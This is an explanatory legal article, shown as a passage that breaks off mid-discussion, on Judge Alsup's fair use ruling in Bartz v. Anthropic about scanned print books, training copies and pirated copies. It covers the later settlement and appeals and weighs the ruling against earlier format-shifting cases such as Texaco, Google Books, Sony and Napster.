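# Fair use of scanned print books: digital libraries and AI training copies

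## What did the court rule about Anthropic's scanned books?

In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic's scanning of print books for an internal digital library was fair use, meaning that United States copyright law allowed it without the copyright owners' permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had bought millions of print books, cut them up, scanned the pages, thrown away the paper and kept the scans. Alsup held that copying books from the library to train the language models that generate Claude's text was also fair use, though for a different reason. He held that filling the library with files from pirate sites was not fair use.

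The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the Bartz order for short, on 23 June 2025. The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson had sued Anthropic in August 2024, and two companies that market Bartz's and Johnson's work later joined them as plaintiffs. The case came to cover nine of the writers' books. None of the plaintiffs had given Anthropic permission to copy anything.

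### Copyright, first sale and fair use

Section 106 of the Copyright Act lists the rights that belong only to the copyright owner. For a book, the relevant ones here are the rights to make copies, prepare derivative works and distribute copies to the public. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation, film version or abridgment. Anyone who does these things without permission infringes the copyright, unless another part of the Act allows it.

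Under section 109, the basis of what lawyers call first sale, whoever owns a lawful copy of a book may keep, resell, lend or destroy it without asking the author. This is why second-hand bookshops need no licence and authors earn nothing from used sales. But first sale covers only the copy the owner bought. Scanning a book makes a second copy, and the right to make copies stays with the copyright owner. So scanning a paperback and then destroying it is still infringement unless the scan is fair use.

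Section 107 contains the fair use rule. It mentions some typical purposes (criticism, news reporting, teaching, research) and then directs courts to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work more than published.
3. The amount of the work that the user copied, which courts judge mainly against what the purpose reasonably required.
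4. The effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together in light of copyright's purpose, and the party that did the copying has to prove that its use was fair.

Much of the argument in *Bartz* was about the purpose and character of Anthropic's copying, particularly whether it was transformative. A use is transformative when it gives the copied work a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), for example, Google had copied photographs from websites at reduced size and used these thumbnails in its image search. The thumbnails directed users to the full-sized pictures, which is a different purpose from that of the photographs themselves.

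Before applying the factors, a court has to decide what "the use" is, and that decision can settle the case. The Supreme Court addressed this in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. Alsup drew three points from the ruling. First, when a copier uses the same work in several ways, a court must judge each use separately. Second, the test is objective, so it depends on what the copier did with the work, not what the copier intended. Third, a court should define each use narrowly enough that one fair use doesn't excuse other copying that infringes.

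Both sides in Bartz argued over an older case that shows how this works in practice, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1992). Texaco had paid for the scientific articles in its central library. Its researchers copied articles for their own desk files and occasionally used a copy in the laboratory. The same article could therefore be a paid-for copy in the library, an infringing copy in a desk file, and plausibly a fair use in the laboratory.

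### How Anthropic built its library

Anthropic began collecting books in 2021, at first by downloading pirated copies, and had more than seven million of these by the middle of 2022. As it trained successive models, it became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate one. It also became, in an employee's words, "not so gung ho about" training on the pirated files "for legal reasons", but it kept them.

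In February 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to obtain "all the books in the world" while avoiding as much as possible of what chief executive Dario Amodei had called the "legal/practice/business slog". That spring Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers asking about licensing books for AI training, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements had he kept going, since another large technology company soon made such a deal with a major publisher.

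Turvey's team at Anthropic wrote to big book distributors and retailers about buying print copies in bulk for a "research library". Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, often second-hand. Its contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and discarded the paper. Each book became a PDF with page images and machine-readable text. The PDFs of softcover books also included the covers. Anthropic compiled its own catalogue of bibliographic details. It scanned all nine of the plaintiffs' books.

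The scans went into the same central library as the pirated files. Turvey said in his deposition that the library was a way to create a large body of information that the company would use for research or to inform its products. Engineers could open any of the books, and Anthropic kept improving the tools for searching them. To train a model, engineers copied the books they thought best for it, and they revised the selection over time. Anthropic trained two models on selections that included scanned print books, and each selection included only a fraction of the scans the company held.

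Anthropic planned to "store everything forever", and an employee saw no compelling reason to delete a book even if nobody ever used it for training. The company kept books that it had decided never to train on, or never to train on again.

So far as the evidence showed, Anthropic did not lend, sell or display the scanned books to anyone outside the company, and the authors did not allege that it had. Its "library" was a private store with no borrowers, and Alsup repeatedly cited that fact in explaining why the scans were lawful.

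He also noted that the scanning contractors may have made extra copies before delivering the finished files. Neither side raised the point, so he didn't rule on whether such copies are lawful. Almost any company that hires out its scanning would face the same question.

### Project Panama

The public knew little of the paperwork behind this operation when Alsup ruled, because the parties had filed much of it under seal. That changed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026). In it Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, complained of an early "epidemic of oversealing" on both sides, reviewed the disputed redactions one by one, and ordered the parties to publish by noon on 21 January 2026 whatever she had refused to seal.

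Her list of exhibits gives some idea of the scale of the effort. It includes a book-scanning proposal, an inventory of the consumer books that one supplier still had available, an email to the Mexican bookseller Oceano, an email about "PR Risk", and documents called "Data Acquisition Opportunity 2025" and "Panama Partnership". Minutes of a content-acquisition meeting list subject areas and formats such as consumer non-fiction, textbooks and religion. She also unsealed a passage from the authors' brief claiming that maths and science books improve a model's coding. The claim that fiction improves its prose was already public.

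According to notes of monthly meetings with the finance department, Anthropic intended to treat the books as a capital asset, which Martínez-Olguín explained as "kept forever and accounted for as such". Companies do not usually account for the raw material for a single job that way. The notes are consistent with Alsup's finding that the library existed independently of any particular round of training.

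Martínez-Olguín let Anthropic withhold many of the exact figures. In several filings, readers can now see the written unit but not the number before it. But she ordered the company to disclose the quantities in the scanning proposal, reasoning that the volume of the effort bears on the merits.

The name "Project Panama" does not appear in the Bartz order. It became widely known through the Washington Post's reporting on the released files. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) relayed the Post's main finding to the publishing trade, that Anthropic had internally described the project as its "effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and had not wanted anyone to know about it. According to Tech Brew (2026), the project ramped up in early 2024, and the company considered buying from libraries, including "chronically underfunded"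 ones, and from used-book stores such as the Strand. It eventually spent tens of millions of dollars on used books, whose spines were cut off with a "hydraulic powered cutting machine".

These second-hand accounts of the documents add detail to Alsup's facts without contradicting them. He already knew that the company wanted every book in the world and that it destroyed the print copies it scanned. The secrecy is new, but it probably makes little legal difference. On Alsup's reading of Warhol, a copier's thoughts and feelings matter only if they help show what the copier did with the work, so embarrassment about the scanning would not in itself make it unfair.

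Alsup rejected Anthropic's argument that the library was an integral part of the training and shared the training's justification. Some coverage has muddled this part of the ruling. An essay in Washington Monthly (2026), for example, attributed to him the view that destructively scanning books into an archive for training AI is transformative.

### The three results

Alsup ruled on a motion for summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide a question without a trial because the undisputed facts are enough to settle it. Anthropic filed the motion early, on fair use alone, before Alsup had decided whether the authors could represent a wider class. On such a motion, a judge must resolve doubts about the facts in favour of the other side, so Alsup took the authors' account of the evidence as true wherever the record allowed it. For instance, he assumed that the trained models had memorised books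 almost word for word.

Anthropic argued that it had made only one use of the books, training, so any justification for training would also cover the scans and even the pirated downloads. The authors argued that there were at least two uses, building a broad library of potentially useful books and training particular models on changing selections from it. They also argued that converting print books to digital files was itself infringement. Alsup agreed with the authors that there was more than one use, largely because Anthropic had kept so many books that it did not train on. He then applied the four fair use factors to each group of copies.

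| | Purpose and character | Nature of the work | Amount copied | Effect on the market | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanned library copies | for fair use | against | for | neutral | fair use |
| Training copies | for | against | for | for | fair use |
| Pirated copies | against | against | against | against | not fair use |

The U.S. Copyright Office's Fair Use Index entry for *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* lists every factor as pointing in the same direction.

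The nature of the work counts against Anthropic in all three rows because the books are creative writing and Alsup accepted that the company chose them for that quality. This factor made little difference to the outcome, and for the scanned copies he called it only a slight consideration.

Alsup ruled that the scanning was fair use because Anthropic had replaced each print book it bought with a single digital copy. It destroyed the print copy, and the digital one had the same content, took up less room and could be searched by staff. Nobody outside the company received a copy. Alsup concluded that the law should treat the digital copy as if the purchased book itself had gone into the library. He found the market factor neutral because, although he assumed that the authors lost some sales of digital editions, he held that the Copyright Act does not protect them against that loss.

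Alsup's reasoning about the scans does not depend on training. If he is right, a law firm or museum that bought, scanned and discarded its books to save shelf space could use the same defense, even if it had no AI model. He would probably have found the scans lawful even if he had ruled against the training, though not the copies made for training.

Alsup ruled that those training copies were fair use because he considered it "exceedingly transformative" to use books to teach a model to write new text, and because the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work. He said such an allegation would have made it a different case. He found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated copies. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so this finding did not end the dispute over the pirated copies, and Alsup sent it to a trial that would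 also decide damages.

None of the rows covers copies that engineers made from the central library for purposes other than training. Hundreds of engineers had access to the library, and some made such copies. Alsup declined to rule in Anthropic's favour on these copies, including those taken from lawfully scanned books, because the company had disclosed so little about them. He expressly left the question open, so his finding that Anthropic could keep a scan did not mean its staff could do anything they liked with it.

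The authors sued over unauthorised copying under section 106(1) and told the court they were not alleging any breach of the right to prepare derivative works. Alsup said in passing that a change of format would not count as a derivative work, since it neither adds nor removes content, but no claim before him required a decision on that point.

### The order's standing as precedent

A federal district judge's ruling decides the case before that judge. Other judges, even in the same district, may find its reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic had another summary judgment motion before Judge Eumi K. Lee, also of the Northern District of California, in a suit by Concord Music Group and others. Lee is free to follow Alsup's ruling or not. A digital rights group supported Anthropic in the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation*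 (2026).

The Bartz order could have gained wider force only if an appeals court had adopted its reasoning. The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, has not reviewed the fair use ruling. Anthropic sought permission to appeal the ruling before the case ended, but in August 2025 Alsup refused to pause proceedings for an appeal, according to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Settlement with Authors Could Set an AI Industry Precedent* (2025).

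A separate petition to the Ninth Circuit concerned a different decision, the certification of a class. The authors had proposed one class for pirated books and another for books that Anthropic had bought, scanned and used in training, but the court certified only a class of owners of books from two pirate collections. Anthropic argued that the certification was rushed and put "inordinate pressure" on the company to settle, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025).

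The two sides had finished their written arguments on the petition when they settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion in August 2025. Martínez-Olguín, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the settled claims again. One class member had objected that the settlement should end training on scanned books, but Martínez-Olguín answered that this went beyond anything the settlement could provide. The settlement requires the destruction of pirated files but, in her account of its terms, nothing similar for the scans. Class members kept their claims over anything Anthropic does from 25 August 2025 onward, which on its face would include any new scanning of their books.

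The deadline for appeals passed on 19 August 2026. Two notices of appeal were filed, both by lawyers whom the court had left out of the fee award. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, pointed out that one notice covers the judgment and "all prior orders encompassed in that decision", although the firms that filed it said they intended to focus on fees. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026), reported that both notices challenge only the fee portion.

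The authors' lawyers told the court the same on 2 September. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) adds that no class member or objector appealed in time, and that one objector posted her request too late, on 25 August. So the fair use ruling was still unreviewed on 2 September, and the only remaining appeals came from lawyers arguing about money, who have no obvious reason to reopen it.

Anthropic (2026) notified the court that six writers who had opted out of the settlement sued it, Google, OpenAI, Meta and four other companies in December 2025 over the same alleged conduct, and that another writer who had opted out filed a similar case in March 2026. If either suit reaches judgment, the Ninth Circuit may still decide the fair use question that the settlement kept from it.

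## Why did the judge treat scanning and discarding a print book as fair use?

Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took only about four of the 32 pages in his Bartz order to decide that turning Anthropic's print books into files had a fair purpose. The question was narrow because the authors did not claim that Anthropic had failed to pay for these library copies. They objected only to the change from paper to digital.

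Alsup started from the fact that Anthropic had bought the books "fair and square". Under the first sale doctrine, it could therefore dispose of each copy as it saw fit. It could also have kept the books permanently and let its staff use them in all the ordinary ways. Anthropic therefore had to justify only the change from print to PDF.

The judge found that a digital library takes up less space than a print one and that people can search it. In his view, neither advantage is a creative property of the work. Shelf space is a physical property of "the frame around the work", and searching yields information about the work. A novel's sentences are the same in the PDF as in the paperback. On this reasoning, a buyer who scans a novel gets a more convenient format for a text they already had and takes nothing further from the author.

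Alsup cited a remark in Texaco that microfilming purchased articles to save space might be transformative. He also cited the Google Books litigation, in which courts approved scanning for search, and *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Supreme Court allowed home taping of television. He concluded that converting a print book to a file for storage and search was transformative "for that reason alone".

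This stretches the meaning of "transformative". A transformative copy normally has a purpose that the original lacks, as Google's thumbnails did. Anthropic's staff could read a scan for the same reasons as the paperback, and the scan replaced the original, which Anthropic threw away. Alsup seems to have reasoned that the scan replaced only a copy Anthropic had already paid for. The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for American writers, thinks he got the law wrong. Its *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* cites two appeals court rulings, *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* and *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, which in the Guild's view "firmly establish that converting from one format to another is not transformative".

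### Why training did not justify the scans

In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Anthropic asked only whether using the books to train models was fair, and did not ask for a ruling on format. It described all the copying as "a back-end step, invisible to the public" and cited cases in which courts had excused behind-the-scenes copying, including the copying of a games console's operating system to make compatible games.

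Alsup was sceptical at the hearing in May 2025. He asked whether the court in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) had "expressly and explicitly" held that the original copying of the books was fair. Anthropic's *Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) argued that it had, and Anthropic had a decent argument based on the history of the case. The Authors Guild had urged the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, to judge Google's scanning separately from its search tool, calling digitisation a "mechanical conversion" no better than photocopying. The Second Circuit ruled for Google anyway. It also described its earlier decision in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), about university libraries in the same project, as holding that both making the digital copies and using them for search were fair.

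Alsup read those cases differently. The libraries already held authorised copies, he wrote, and immediately put every scan to a further fair use, such as searching or giving access to people who cannot read print. He made this comparison while discussing the pirated copies, but the point about immediate use also counts against Anthropic's theory of the scans. It is hard to see how training could justify scans that no engineer selected for it. Alsup also took Texaco to show that an exciting end product does not excuse every copy made in producing it.

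Alsup's narrower ground avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on training, but it imposes more conditions. Buying the book and getting rid of the paper are part of what makes the scan lawful. If training had excused the scans, as Anthropic argued, it would have made little difference whether the company kept the paper, borrowed the books from a university, or got them from a pirate site.

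Anthropic kept arguing for the broader theory after the ruling. Its *Reply in Support of Motion for an Order Permitting Interlocutory Appeal* (2025), filed that August, argued that a court must judge each step of the copying by its "ultimate purpose". It relied on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a dispute over software code that Google had copied for its Android phones. The Supreme Court noted there that Google had copied the code partly to let programmers perform particular tasks, which was the reason the code existed. The Court then also considered what Google was building, a new platform for smartphones. By the same logic, Anthropic said, Alsup had stopped too early when he described the library's purpose as keeping books for "any number of further uses". Anthropic argued that it only develops language models, so any use of its library had to serve that end, and that it kept the files because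 it would need them for the next model.

This argument has some merit. A company that trains one model after another has an obvious reason to keep its data, and Alsup knew little about the library's other uses, partly because Anthropic had resisted disclosing them. But Anthropic was really challenging the ruling on pirated copies. It complained that Alsup's evidence for a general-purpose library either concerned model development or "pertained only to books purchased for scanning", which comes close to conceding that the scanned books did form such a library. Anthropic had little reason to dispute that part because it had won on the scans.

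### Reproduction, and the number of copies

Alsup went through the rights of reproduction, adaptation and distribution, asking whether the format change took anything that the Copyright Act reserves to authors.

Reproduction was the difficult issue, since a PDF of a novel is plainly a copy of it. Alsup did not deny that Anthropic had made copies, but he called the case an "unusual situation" because one copy had entirely replaced another. Anthropic began with one print book and ended with one file. He contrasted this with the cases he had cited, in which the number of copies rose by at least one, and with *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), in which users of a file-sharing service made millions of copies.

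| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's scans | One print book | One file | None |
| Texaco | One purchased article | The article and a copy | At least one more |
| Google Books | A library's print book | The book, Google's file and the libraries' files | At least one more |
| Sony | A television broadcast | A viewer's recording | At least one more |
| Napster | Users' music files | The same files, plus copies on strangers' computers | "Millions" more |

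*From Books to Bots* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, treats the destruction of the paper copies as a key consideration in the ruling. If Anthropic buys a thousand books, scans them and throws them away, there are still only a thousand copies. If it kept the paper, there would be two thousand, and it could sell the paper copies second-hand while keeping the text. A thousand readers might then buy those copies instead of new ones.

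Alsup went further and called the scanning "even more clearly transformative" than the copying in Texaco, Google Books and Sony, because the number of copies had not risen. That doesn't follow, because the number of copies affects how far the copying might displace sales, not whether a copy has a new purpose. Google's scans increased the number of copies of each book and still served a purpose that the printed books could not, since no reader can search a million volumes by hand.

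The Copyright Act gives the owner the right to make copies and has no rule about the net number of copies. Anthropic made a copy as soon as it scanned a page, while the paper still existed. The copy count therefore can't show that the scanning fell outside the reproduction right, only help show that it was fair use, which is how Alsup used it.

The count also depends on which copies a court includes. Alsup compared each scan with the print book it came from and considered every other copy in a different part of his analysis. A count of every file in Anthropic's central library would include at least six copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*, five of them pirated and at least one scanned. Any training copies would add to that total, and Anthropic said it would be impractical even to estimate how many of those it had made.

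In the *Order on Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Alsup noted that the company had tried to buy each book only once, partly because training on several copies of the same text makes a model memorise it and perform worse. For the scans alone, the plan therefore seems to have been roughly one purchase per title and one file per purchase, although the Bartz order allows that the library held more than one scan of some titles.

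### Adaptation, and footnote 4

The adaptation right covers derivative works, and Alsup did not think a scan was one because it leaves the text unchanged. Beyond the examples listed in the Copyright Act, a modified version is a derivative work only if it is itself an original work of authorship.

Alsup contrasted Anthropic's scanning with *Mirage Editions v. Albuquerque A.R.T.* (1988), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that took pictures from an art book and mounted them on ceramic tiles. The company had bought the book, but it still lost because the court thought it had turned the pictures into something new. Anthropic also took books apart, but it only scanned the same pages into a file.

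Alsup added in footnote 4 of the Bartz order that, even if changing a book's format did infringe the adaptation right, the plaintiffs had conceded that they were suing only over reproduction. He declined to say whether the concession also affected the copies that Anthropic had broken into tokens (short strings of characters turned into numbers) or the copies that the trained models had supposedly memorised. Anthropic hadn't relied on the concession, and he had found those copies fair anyway.

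The concession binds only the plaintiffs who made it, so another author could still argue that a scan is a derivative work. That argument looks weak because a scan changes so little about the book.

The authors probably benefited from conceding the point. Anthropic had objected to a class action, arguing that working out who owned the rights in millions of books would be a nightmare. Alsup replied in the class certification order that the concession had largely answered this objection, because only the owners of the reproduction right now mattered. For example, film companies had bought successive options on Graeber's *The Good Nurse*, and other publishers had acquired translation rights for Italian and Czech editions. A class limited to the reproduction right could leave all of them out.

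### Distribution

Anthropic kept the scans in its own library, so Alsup found that the scanning did not involve the right to distribute copies to the public. He compared the scanning with *Lewis Galoob Toys v. Nintendo* (1992), a case about a device that let players alter the display of video games they had already bought. The Ninth Circuit allowed the device, partly because it produced no extra copies of the game.

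He also cited *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) for the idea that search can be transformative even when it results in some distribution. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts so that its clients could search them, but the Second Circuit still ruled against the company because it also let clients watch the clips they found. Anthropic's scans raised no such problem as long as nobody outside the company could read them.

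### Could the authors charge more for a digital copy?

The authors complained that Anthropic had got digital books for the price of used print books, when a buyer normally has to pay the digital price. Alsup assumed that the authors might have wanted to charge Anthropic more for digital copies than for print ones, and that they would have succeeded if the law had barred the company from scanning.

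Suppose a used paperback costs $5 and a digital copy of the same book costs $15. For a million books, Anthropic saves $10 million by scanning. The authors and their publishers lose $15 million in sales, because they earn nothing when a second-hand dealer sells a book.

Alsup answered that copyright does not protect this income, relying on *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013). Supap Kirtsaeng, a student from Thailand, had resold in the United States textbooks that his family and friends bought more cheaply at home. The Supreme Court held that first sale covers copies lawfully made abroad, so Wiley could not stop him. Wiley objected that the ruling would make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to charge different prices in different countries. The majority agreed that it might be harder, but found no basic principle of copyright law that entitles publishers to divide markets in this way.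 Alsup quoted the Court's remark that nothing in the Constitution's language suggests a right to charge different buyers different prices "for the same book". He treated the print and digital versions as the same book, so the authors could not insist on a higher price for the digital one.

The comparison with Kirtsaeng v. Wiley holds up to a point, because both cases concern a seller who wants to charge one group of buyers more than another and a buyer who avoids the higher price by buying a cheaper lawful copy. But Kirtsaeng resold the same physical books that Wiley had printed, which the first-sale doctrine expressly allows the owner of a lawful copy to do. Anthropic made new files, and the doctrine gives no right to make them. An author who licenses an e-book is doing more than dividing a market, because the licence gets its value from the right to make copies.

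Kirtsaeng establishes only that, if Anthropic's scanning was otherwise fair, the authors' loss of the higher price is no reason to forbid it. Whether it was otherwise fair depends on whether replacing one copy with another, without adding to the total, leaves the reproduction right unharmed. If it does, the authors had only a preference about price, which Kirtsaeng does not protect. But if the reproduction right includes control over the format in which a reader owns a book, the lost digital sales are exactly the kind of harm that copyright exists to prevent.

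As Anthropic reminded Alsup, the authors' complaint was nearly the same as the Authors Guild's in HathiTrust. The Guild had argued that every digital copy a library made instead of buying one was a lost sale, but the Second Circuit still found fair use. The libraries' scans in that case supported a search tool and access for print-disabled readers, and Anthropic argued that its own scans likewise served a new purpose, training. Alsup had rejected that theory for Anthropic's library, so he relied on Kirtsaeng to answer the lost-sales argument.

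### How the four factors came out

On the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, Alsup also considered that Anthropic is a business. Its Claude service was earning over a billion dollars a year, and he assumed that the company had benefited from the scanning, since it probably would not have done it otherwise. But he treated commercial gain as relevant but not decisive. He gave the most weight to whether the format change exploited anything that the Act reserves to copyright owners, and he had already decided that it did not. He concluded that the factor strongly favoured fair use.

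The nature of the books weighed slightly against fair use, although all nine were published. Alsup saw this factor mainly as a way to help assess the others. It mattered little here because creative and factual books take up shelf space in much the same way.

Copying a whole book usually weighs against fair use under the third factor, but converting a print library to digital requires copying each book in full. Alsup wrote that copying the entire work was "exactly what this purpose required". He added that there was no surplus copying, because Anthropic had destroyed the print originals. The lack of an extra copy helped Anthropic on this factor as well as the first.

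Alsup found the market factor neutral because, following reasoning he took from Kirtsaeng, he held that the Act does not reserve the lost digital sales to the authors. He had said much the same about lost licensing fees for training, but there he found that the factor favoured fair use. He did not explain the difference. Perhaps it is that a scan, unlike a training copy, can replace a book that someone would otherwise buy.

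The authors also argued that digital copies are easier to leak than paper ones. Alsup answered that extensive discovery, the stage at which each side must disclose evidence to the other, had found no sign that Anthropic meant to redistribute the scans or was unable to secure them against outsiders. If copies did leak, the authors could sue over them. The U.S. Copyright Office includes this limit in its summary of the finding, describing a change of format "absent any further dissemination of the works".

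The judge's confidence is in slight tension with another passage, where he criticised Anthropic's library, in comparison with the Google project, for lacking internal controls on access and use. He was discussing the pirated copies there, but the scans were in the same library. The two passages are compatible, since the criticism concerns employees and his confidence concerns outsiders, but a court with evidence of a leak might well find that the market factor weighs against the company.

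Alsup dismissed the commercial motive, the higher digital price and the lost sales for the same reason, that the Act does not reserve to authors the choice between print and digital once a buyer has paid for a copy. A judge who disagreed would have to reconsider both the first and fourth factors. Only the third would still clearly favour Anthropic, and even that finding depends on accepting the purpose of the scanning.

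When Alsup finally weighed the factors, he found the scans fair because Anthropic had destroyed the print copy and had not redistributed the digital one. He did not repeat his earlier points about shelf space and searching.

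## Does the ruling fit earlier cases on changing the format of a copy?

Earlier cases give the ruling on Anthropic's scans some support, but none settles the question. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited no decision in which a buyer had copied a whole work, destroyed the original and kept the copy for its own staff. He relied on a passing remark about microfilm, on cases about home taping and book search, and on a contrast with file sharing. He did not cite several rulings against companies that copied what they or their customers had bought, including one from the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions he must follow.

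Much of the argument concerns space-shifting, which means copying a work you already own so that you can use it somewhere else, such as copying a CD to a portable player. Anthropic did something similar, usually called format-shifting, when it converted print books to PDFs.

### Saving space

The microfilm remark comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc.* (1992), a trial ruling by Judge Pierre Leval of the Southern District of New York. Texaco employed 400 to 500 research scientists, and the two sides agreed to examine the files of just one, Donald Chickering, a chemical engineer they picked at random. From his files, the publishers chose photocopies of eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*.

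Texaco argued that a photocopy was more useful to Chickering than the journal. He could write in the margins, take it into a laboratory where chemicals might damage the original, and file ten pages instead of a 200-page issue. Leval saw some merit in the argument, writing that copying an article onto plastic paper for use in the wet, onto metal to resist heat, or onto microfilm to save space "might be a persuasive transformative use".

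Leval still ruled against Texaco. The company had three subscriptions to the journal for hundreds of scientists, and he found that the photocopying was mainly meant to give many of them their own copies. He therefore did not need to decide whether microfilming was fair, and said only that it might be.

The Second Circuit upheld the result in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (Newman, 1994), but "not for precisely the same reasons" as Leval. It confined its decision to systematic copying by an institution and left open whether an independent researcher could do the same. Alsup quoted the appeals court's comment that making articles less bulky might have tipped the first factor towards Texaco if that had been the dominant purpose of the copying.

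Alsup found that Anthropic scanned the books for storage and searching and did not multiply its copies. Texaco therefore gives his ruling some support, although both courts in that case were discussing a hypothetical.

Leval also cared about how many people one purchase served, a point that is harder for Anthropic to answer. He said that Texaco's argument might have had considerable force if Chickering had been the only user of the subscription and had made an extra copy for the laboratory. The second copy may be fair in that example because the same person uses both. Anthropic's library still has only one copy of each book, but hundreds of engineers could open the file.

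If fifty engineers wanted the same textbook on the same afternoon, Anthropic would need fifty paper copies or a queue, but only one scan. Texaco got much the same advantage from its photocopier. Alsup's account of the facts doesn't suggest that Anthropic's engineers used the library this way, since they mostly looked through books to choose training material. But a law firm or laboratory whose staff read scans for their work would have trouble relying on the microfilm remark.

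### Searching

Alsup's other reason for calling the scans transformative was that Anthropic's staff could search them. Leval, by then an appeals judge, also wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google*. He found the scanning transformative because Google's search tool, which showed only short extracts, gave people information about the books without letting them read the books. The same court had already approved the university libraries' search tool in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*.

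An engineer who searches Anthropic's library for books on a subject also gets information about books, but could then open a book and read it. When discussing training, Alsup himself praised Google's limits on extracts for preventing "its search tool from devolving into a reading tool". The Google and HathiTrust decisions are good authority for scanning a book to search it, but weaker authority for keeping the scan as the copy that people read.

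The HathiTrust libraries also used their scans to give complete digital texts to people whose disabilities prevented them from reading print. The Second Circuit held that this was fair use but declined to call it transformative, because these readers wanted the text for the same reason as everyone else. It found that giving access to people who could not otherwise read the books was sufficient justification.

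The libraries also kept scans in case they lost a print copy and could not replace it at a fair price. Alsup listed this among the fair uses in the case, but the Second Circuit did not rule on it. The court sent the question back to the trial court because it was unclear whether the plaintiffs owned the copyright in any book that a library might need to replace in this way. A ruling on preservation would have helped Anthropic's case, since preservation copies are complete texts that a library stores in case it needs them.

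### Copying for private convenience

Alsup took the Supreme Court's approval of home taping in *Sony v. Universal* to mean that a person can copy a work without usurping any rightful interest of its owner. He thought it important that the Court expected most viewers not to distribute their tapes. Anthropic's scans fit that reasoning because they stayed inside the company.

But the Supreme Court also relied on the fact that the viewers were not making money. It said that copying for profit would be "presumptively unfair". In his Texaco ruling, Leval read Sony as allowing copying that was not transformative only if it was noncommercial. On that reading, a copier can win the first factor with a new purpose or with a noncommercial one that society generally accepts. Anthropic is a business, so it would need a new purpose. Leval also noted that the Supreme Court saw no observable loss to the value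 of the programmes, whereas Alsup assumed that Anthropic's scanning cost the authors some digital sales.

The Second Circuit later read *Sony* differently. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), it explained home taping as a use of technology to deliver programmes more efficiently to people already entitled to receive them. Leval (2018), in *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc*, adopted that explanation and listed home taping among the transformative uses. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology industry trade group, pointed out that lawyers typically treat *Sony* as the model of a fair use that is not transformative.

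Alsup sided with the newer reading when he wrote that Anthropic's scanning was even more clearly transformative than the taping in Sony, but he didn't explain why. A commercial company can't rely on Sony under the older reading, but under the newer one Anthropic looks rather like the home viewer, because it had paid for a book that it could keep forever and wanted a more convenient way to use it.

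The Ninth Circuit has made one favorable comment about space-shifting, in a case about a portable music player called the Rio. The record industry's trade association sued the Rio's maker under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which requires makers of certain digital recorders to install copying controls and pay royalties. The court ruled for the maker. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, O'Scannlain (1999) wrote that the Rio merely made portable, or space-shifted, files already on a user's hard drive, and he called this "paradigmatic noncommercial personal use".

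Alsup did not cite Diamond, and it would not have helped him much. O'Scannlain was interpreting the 1992 Act, whose main purpose was to protect home copying, rather than applying the fair use factors, and he mentioned Sony only as a comparison. His remark also covers only noncommercial personal use, which does not describe Anthropic's library.

In *A&M Records v. Napster*, eighteen record companies sued Napster, whose users copied music files from one another over the internet. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel (2000), of the same court as Alsup, described the dispute as one about "the boundary between sharing and theft". Napster argued that some users were only space-shifting, because they were downloading songs they already owned on CD. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2001 because the same copying distributed the music to the general public.

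Alsup reasonably contrasted Anthropic's copying with Napster, because Anthropic did not distribute its copies. But the Ninth Circuit's reason for rejecting one kind of space-shifting does not make other kinds lawful, so Napster is consistent with his ruling but doesn't really support it.

### Does buying a copy excuse copying it?

The cases that Alsup left out are mostly about companies that had paid for the original. In January 2000 MP3.com launched a service that let people listen to their CDs from any computer with an internet connection. It bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers. Subscribers could play MP3.com's copy of a CD after either proving they owned the CD, by putting it into their computer for a few seconds, or buying it from one of the company's partner shops.

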